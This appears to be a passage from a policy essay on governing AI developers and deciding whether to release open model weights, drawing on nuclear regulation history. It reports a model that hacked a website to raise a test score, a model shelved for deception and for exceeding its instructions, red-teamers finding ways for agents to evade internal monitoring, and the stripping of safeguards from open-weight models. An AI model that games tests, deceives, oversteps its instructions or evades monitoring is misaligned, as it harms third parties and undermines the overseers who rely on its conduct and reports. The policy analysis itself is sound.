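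In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak before reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. The AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor at the time, and the agency had already moved money from safety research to that project.

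The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) reports that regulation received $9 million of the $239 million that the Atomic Energy Commission devoted to civilian reactors in 1969, or less than 4%. By 1974 it received $54 million of $386 million, or 14%.

By then, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed, for different reasons, that the two jobs belonged in different agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the safety work. One critic compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while Nixon wanted to license plants faster during the energy crisis. President Ford signed the law that split the AEC on 11 October 1974, and the new agencies opened the following January, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

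The split did not end serious accidents. In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a privately owned plant in Pennsylvania, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Other plants had suffered similar faults, but nobody had put the reports together and warned operators.

Publicly owned plants had accidents too. In 1975 a technician using a candle to look for air leaks started a seven-hour fire at an Alabama nuclear plant that belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. The worst accident happened in 1986 at Chernobyl, where the Soviet state owned the reactor and the operators had switched off the safety systems for a test. Chernobyl also lacked a containment building like the one that kept most of the radiation inside at Three Mile Island. These cases are too few to show which kind of owner is safest, but they show that an owner without shareholders can still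 be careless.

A separate regulator has its own problems. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of efforts to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The latest include an executive order from President Trump meant to speed up approvals.

### Regulating a company that the government part-owns

The AEC favoured an industry in which it held no shares. A government that owned part of an AI company would also have a financial interest. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, DeHaven (2026) compares such a government to a referee who has bet on one of the teams.

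*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) describes how a government's stake in an AI company could create conflicts of interest. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of the government's shares. Officials might buy AI services from the company. A president might politically pressure the company and claim to be protecting the public's investment.

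A public owner's temptation to relax safety rules grows with the size of its stake. Suppose a strict testing rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%. A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.5 billion at the company's June 2026 valuation, would lose $4.25 billion. The fund in the Sanders bill would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $103. Voters might blame the rule for the smaller payment and not credit it for preventing an accident.

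Part of this conflict already exists at the Commerce Department. It handles 17 of the administration's deals for stakes in companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It also enforces the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

The best reply to DeHaven is that a public stake can be passive, like the separate fund that Kalash proposes. Under that plan, companies would get nothing in return for the stake that exempts them from competition law, liability or safety rules, and they would get no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue. These conditions would remove much of DeHaven's worry, but the fund would not have the power to stop a dangerous launch, so an independent regulator would need it.

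A passive fund also would not help if a government wanted its national lab to win. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, but it also helped launch the EFAI lab and chose the EUROPA consortium to build a European frontier model. If EUROPA's model failed a safety test, the Commission would have to rule against a consortium it had chosen.

### The labs' pauses in 2026

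Private labs held back several times in 2026. In one incident, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said this forced the company to pause training, according to Axios.

In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception in the model, which also went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

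On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to this kind of work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

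Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

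These decisions show that companies with investors can stop a launch or a training run, but not that investors make a lab careful. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it. It would have less commercial reason to worry about harm to people who are not its customers. Both companies also have unusual governance. Executives announced both decisions, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust influenced them. No collectively owned lab works at the frontier, so there is nothing to compare these companies with.

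The companies also chose when to pause and for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic has said a wider pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could prove they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, one of the critics in that article, doubts that Amodei wants to slow down at all.

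Competition law complicates any agreement between labs. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A cooperative lab that made a private agreement with its rivals could face the same accusation. A law requiring every lab to slow down avoids this problem. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with such domestic rules because an international agreement may take longer.

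### Letting outsiders in

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups in November, and can ask them to delay publication.

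This kind of access can reveal problems that a published test would miss. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that two researchers, one of them from METR, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. It has since started monitoring these runs for its most capable models. But OpenAI had invited the researchers, and a lab that disliked their findings could choose not to invite them back.

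### What public developers publish

Apertus is far more open than anything the leading labs sell, but openness is only one part of safety practice. The table compares Apertus 1.5's safety practices with those of the two American labs.

| Practice | Apertus 1.5 | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Published | Secret for their leading models |
| Written principles for the model | Published | Published |
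| Outside assessors with inside access | None announced at release | Yes, on terms agreed with the lab |
| Withdrawing a model after release | Impossible | Possible |

The developers published the weights on 24 July 2026 and promised a technical report with test results in the following weeks, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). This order was risky because nobody could have recalled the copies if outsiders had found a dangerous ability in the report. The announcement does not mention tests for dangerous abilities or a way to report incidents. The charter does not fill these gaps, because it covers how the model should answer but not when its developers should refuse to release it.

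Apertus posed little danger because anyone who wanted to misuse a model could already download a stronger one. A public frontier model would need much more testing, and the staff to do it may be hard to find. The core team for Apertus 1.5 had 23 people, fewer than a quarter of the number Anthropic is moving to safety and security work.

The EU's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. For the large Apertus, with 70 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens, that comes to

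6 × (70 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24

which is just below the threshold. A model with 400 billion weights, the size that EUROPA plans, would pass it if the developers used as much text and every weight took part in each calculation.

### Duties for any owner

Four duties should bind a developer whether it belongs to investors, members or a state:

- Independent testers should examine a powerful model before release, and also while the developer trains it and uses it internally. The developer can remove trade secrets and dangerous details from their report, but it should not be able to choose the testers or delay publication indefinitely.
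- Somebody must have the authority to halt a training run or a launch. The AEC's expert advisers could only advise, and the commissioners overruled them. The person or body with this power should not lose pay or funding for using it, and the developer's budget should not depend on a launch date.
- Developers should report serious incidents to a regulator within a fixed time, including incidents that happen before release. In 1974 the Senate committee wanted the same duty to cover the nuclear industry's suppliers and employees. Someone must also compare the reports and warn other developers, which nobody did before Three Mile Island.
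- The regulator should be separate from any ministry or fund that owns, finances or promotes AI developers, with its own budget and researchers. In the 1950s, congressional staff advised against splitting the AEC because they thought a separate regulator would struggle to recruit experts. Small countries could avoid that problem by sharing one.

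## Deciding whether to release model weights

Who owns a model does not determine whether its weights are published. The members of READ-COOP own the models behind Transkribus and don't let anyone download them. Z.ai, a Chinese company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, has outside shareholders but publishes the weights of its GLM models, which are among the most capable that anyone can download. A public or cooperative owner can choose either course, and can publish weights it first kept private, but it cannot take them back once they are published.

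### Why public developers publish

Taxpayers have already paid to train a public model, and another copy of the weights costs almost nothing, so charging for access would exclude people without saving much money. Publishing the weights also lets others build on the model. CSCS reports that the Basel newsroom Bajour is sharing the tools it built on Apertus with other news organisations. Copies remain available after a developer moves on, as with BLOOM.

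Trust in a model depends as much on what else its developer publishes as on whether it releases the weights. Tan and colleagues point out that outsiders who have only the weights cannot check what data a company used or how it trained the model. A public developer could keep the weights secret and still answer many of the questions that lawyers and auditors ask by publishing its data sources, training records and test results. Researchers who study a model's inner workings would still need the weights.

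### What the owners give up

A developer that hosts its own model can see how people use it, close an abuser's account and fix a fault for everyone at once. It can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. If it discovers that criminals are using a published model to hack hospitals, it can remove the download page, but the existing copies will keep working. The owners' votes also have much less effect, because only a licence binds the people who hold copies.

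Safeguards are also much weaker in a published model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can train a model to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that not every criminal needs the skill to do this, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else. Retraining a model on harmless material can also weaken its safeguards by accident, so a canton that adapts Apertus should test again whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

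Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive retraining, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the existing techniques immature. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. The model can still use dangerous information supplied by a user. A public developer that documents its data is well placed to try filtering it, but has to decide before training starts.

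*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness, since many companies let customers retrain them through an online service. The weakness is real, but a company can cut off a customer it catches misusing the service.

### The test of marginal risk

A dangerous ability matters less if people can already get it elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds compared with a world in which the developer kept the weights secret. A simple version is

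marginal harm = (monthly harm with the release − monthly harm without it) × months until people can download an equally capable model anyway

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

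People can disagree about which existing models a new release should be compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. That score would be alarming if DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both Chinese companies, had not already released downloadable models that did about as well. A closed model with the same ability is a weaker justification for publishing weights, because its developer can monitor users and ban them.

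Comparing each model only with the last one is also risky, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend, which an owner could do by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date.

### What evaluators found in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 a US government agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended monitoring as models improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking.

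The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests how well models can find and exploit security flaws. Through most of 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to ten months on its tests. By mid-2026 the gap was four to seven months, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, at six to seven months on Epoch AI's measure.

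The table compares open-weight and closed models in July 2026. The first row comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of UK AISI. The other rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from Moonshot AI. The evaluators turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure their full ability.

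| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of goals reached in building attacks on a web browser component | GLM-5.2: 21% | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Kimi K3: 17 | Leading US models: 28.5 |
| Attacks of the most severe kind, out of 41 tasks | Kimi K3: 0 | Leading US models: 20 |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so the result applies to small, badly protected organisations rather than to a well-run bank.

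GLM-5.3 seems to have closed much of this gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests and never worked on the protected versions of Claude. Anthropic, which produced the study, sells closed models and benefits from this comparison, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

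Attacks are also becoming cheaper. One long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology that could be misused, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Neither result shows that a person without training could use the answers in a laboratory.

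Most of these results come from tests, but some attackers have already used open-weight models. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This case alone does not establish marginal risk, since the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

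### Two public models, two answers

Releasing the weights of Apertus 1.5 adds almost no danger, even if someone removes all its safeguards, because criminals can already download far stronger models such as GLM-5.3. Its strength in Romansh might help fraudsters write convincing letters in that language, but this risk is small, easy to check, and does not outweigh the benefit to Romansh speakers.

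A partnership of countries that matched the best closed models would face a different choice, because its model would be about six months ahead of anything people could download. Suppose publishing the weights added $300 million a month to the cost of cyberattacks, or $1.8 billion over six months. The only benefits to weigh against this harm are those a hosted service could not provide, such as use on a hospital's own machines. If these were worth $100 million a month, or $600 million in total, the partnership should wait. It should publish if the extra harm were only $50 million a month, or $300 million in total.

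The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows well, and averages are a poor guide if the worst case is an engineered pandemic. The calculation also leaves out that other developers could build on a published frontier model and reach the next dangerous ability sooner. But it shows why an owner might refuse to publish a model in January and safely publish the same model in July.

Public funders can make this decision harder by promising openness before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU required an open model in the competition that the EUROPA consortium won. Publishing that model will probably add little risk if it is less capable than GLM-5.3, but the contract should let the consortium delay publication if the model is stronger than expected.

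### The case for publishing anyway

Keeping weights secret lets a few companies and governments decide who can use powerful AI. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, users had no copies of them to fall back on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralised power and safety research among the benefits of open weights. Someone who fears a permanent concentration of power more than a rise in cybercrime could reasonably accept some marginal risk to prevent that concentration.

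Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can use an open-weight model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies with closed models. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to write a fix and wait for every user to install it.

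Chinese companies will also keep supplying strong open-weight models whatever a public developer decides, at least for now. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company paid the Chinese developers.

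The two committee chairmen who published these figures in November 2026 regard Chinese models as a security risk, but they want American developers to offer open models that can compete on price and performance. Keeping a public model secret when it is no more dangerous than Qwen or GLM would leave businesses with the Chinese models and would not stop any criminals, so the chairmen's reasoning supports publishing such a model but not a much stronger one.

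Their report also mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, countries without their own models would have a stronger reason to want a public one. But releasing a frontier model's weights would carry more marginal risk, because an equally capable model would take longer to become available for download.

### Between secret and published

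Owners can host a model without publishing its weights, as READ-COOP does. CSCS, which already runs Apertus 1.5 for Swiss academics, could also host a model with secret weights. But hosting does not suit users whose documents are too confidential to send to someone else's computers.

Owners can also restrict access to people they have checked. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected security teams through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had a comparable model. *ABC-Bench* (2026) suggests similar arrangements for biology, with some risky abilities available only to accredited researchers. Vetted users can work through a hosted service or receive the weights themselves, but every extra copy makes a leak more likely. If 50 institutions hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of losing them in a year, the chance of at least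 one leak is about 39%. A public owner would also have to publish its admission rules, or small organisations might never get in.

A delay gives defenders time to prepare. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It let selected security partners test the model first. Results that Anthropic published a month after the delay ended suggest that the safeguards were still not strong. Two weeks is also too short for most organisations to find and fix their own weaknesses, so a delay should end when defenders have made specific repairs rather than on a date chosen in advance.

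Developers can also publish a weaker model and keep the strongest one private. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and the Apertus team has published 16 compact models called Apertus Mini. A smaller model may still be unsafe, especially if it was trained to imitate a larger one, so it needs its own tests.

### A decision procedure

Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspended release. Staff at the AI developer Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so a public owner should require outside testers when developers apply it to their own models. The steps below adapt it for a collective owner.

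1. Write down what publication is meant to achieve. If training records or a hosted service would achieve it, the owner may not need to release the weights.
2. Before testing, decide which results would rule out publication, so that nobody can move the limits to suit a finished model.
3. Have independent testers measure what the model can do without its safeguards, especially in hacking and biology. They should include any tools, such as web search, that users could easily add.
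4. Compare the results with the strongest model that people can already download, and with the strongest one from a year or two earlier.
5. If the model adds little to either, publish the weights with the test results and instructions for reporting problems.
6. If it adds a danger that defenders can reduce, host it or give vetted users access. Name the repairs that must happen before publication, and test the model again once they are finished.
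7. If it would give many people serious help with causing mass deaths, keep the weights secret and do not offer that ability through a public service either. A smaller version can go through the same steps separately.
8. Give the final decision to people whose pay and budget do not depend on the release, and repeat the tests for every new version.
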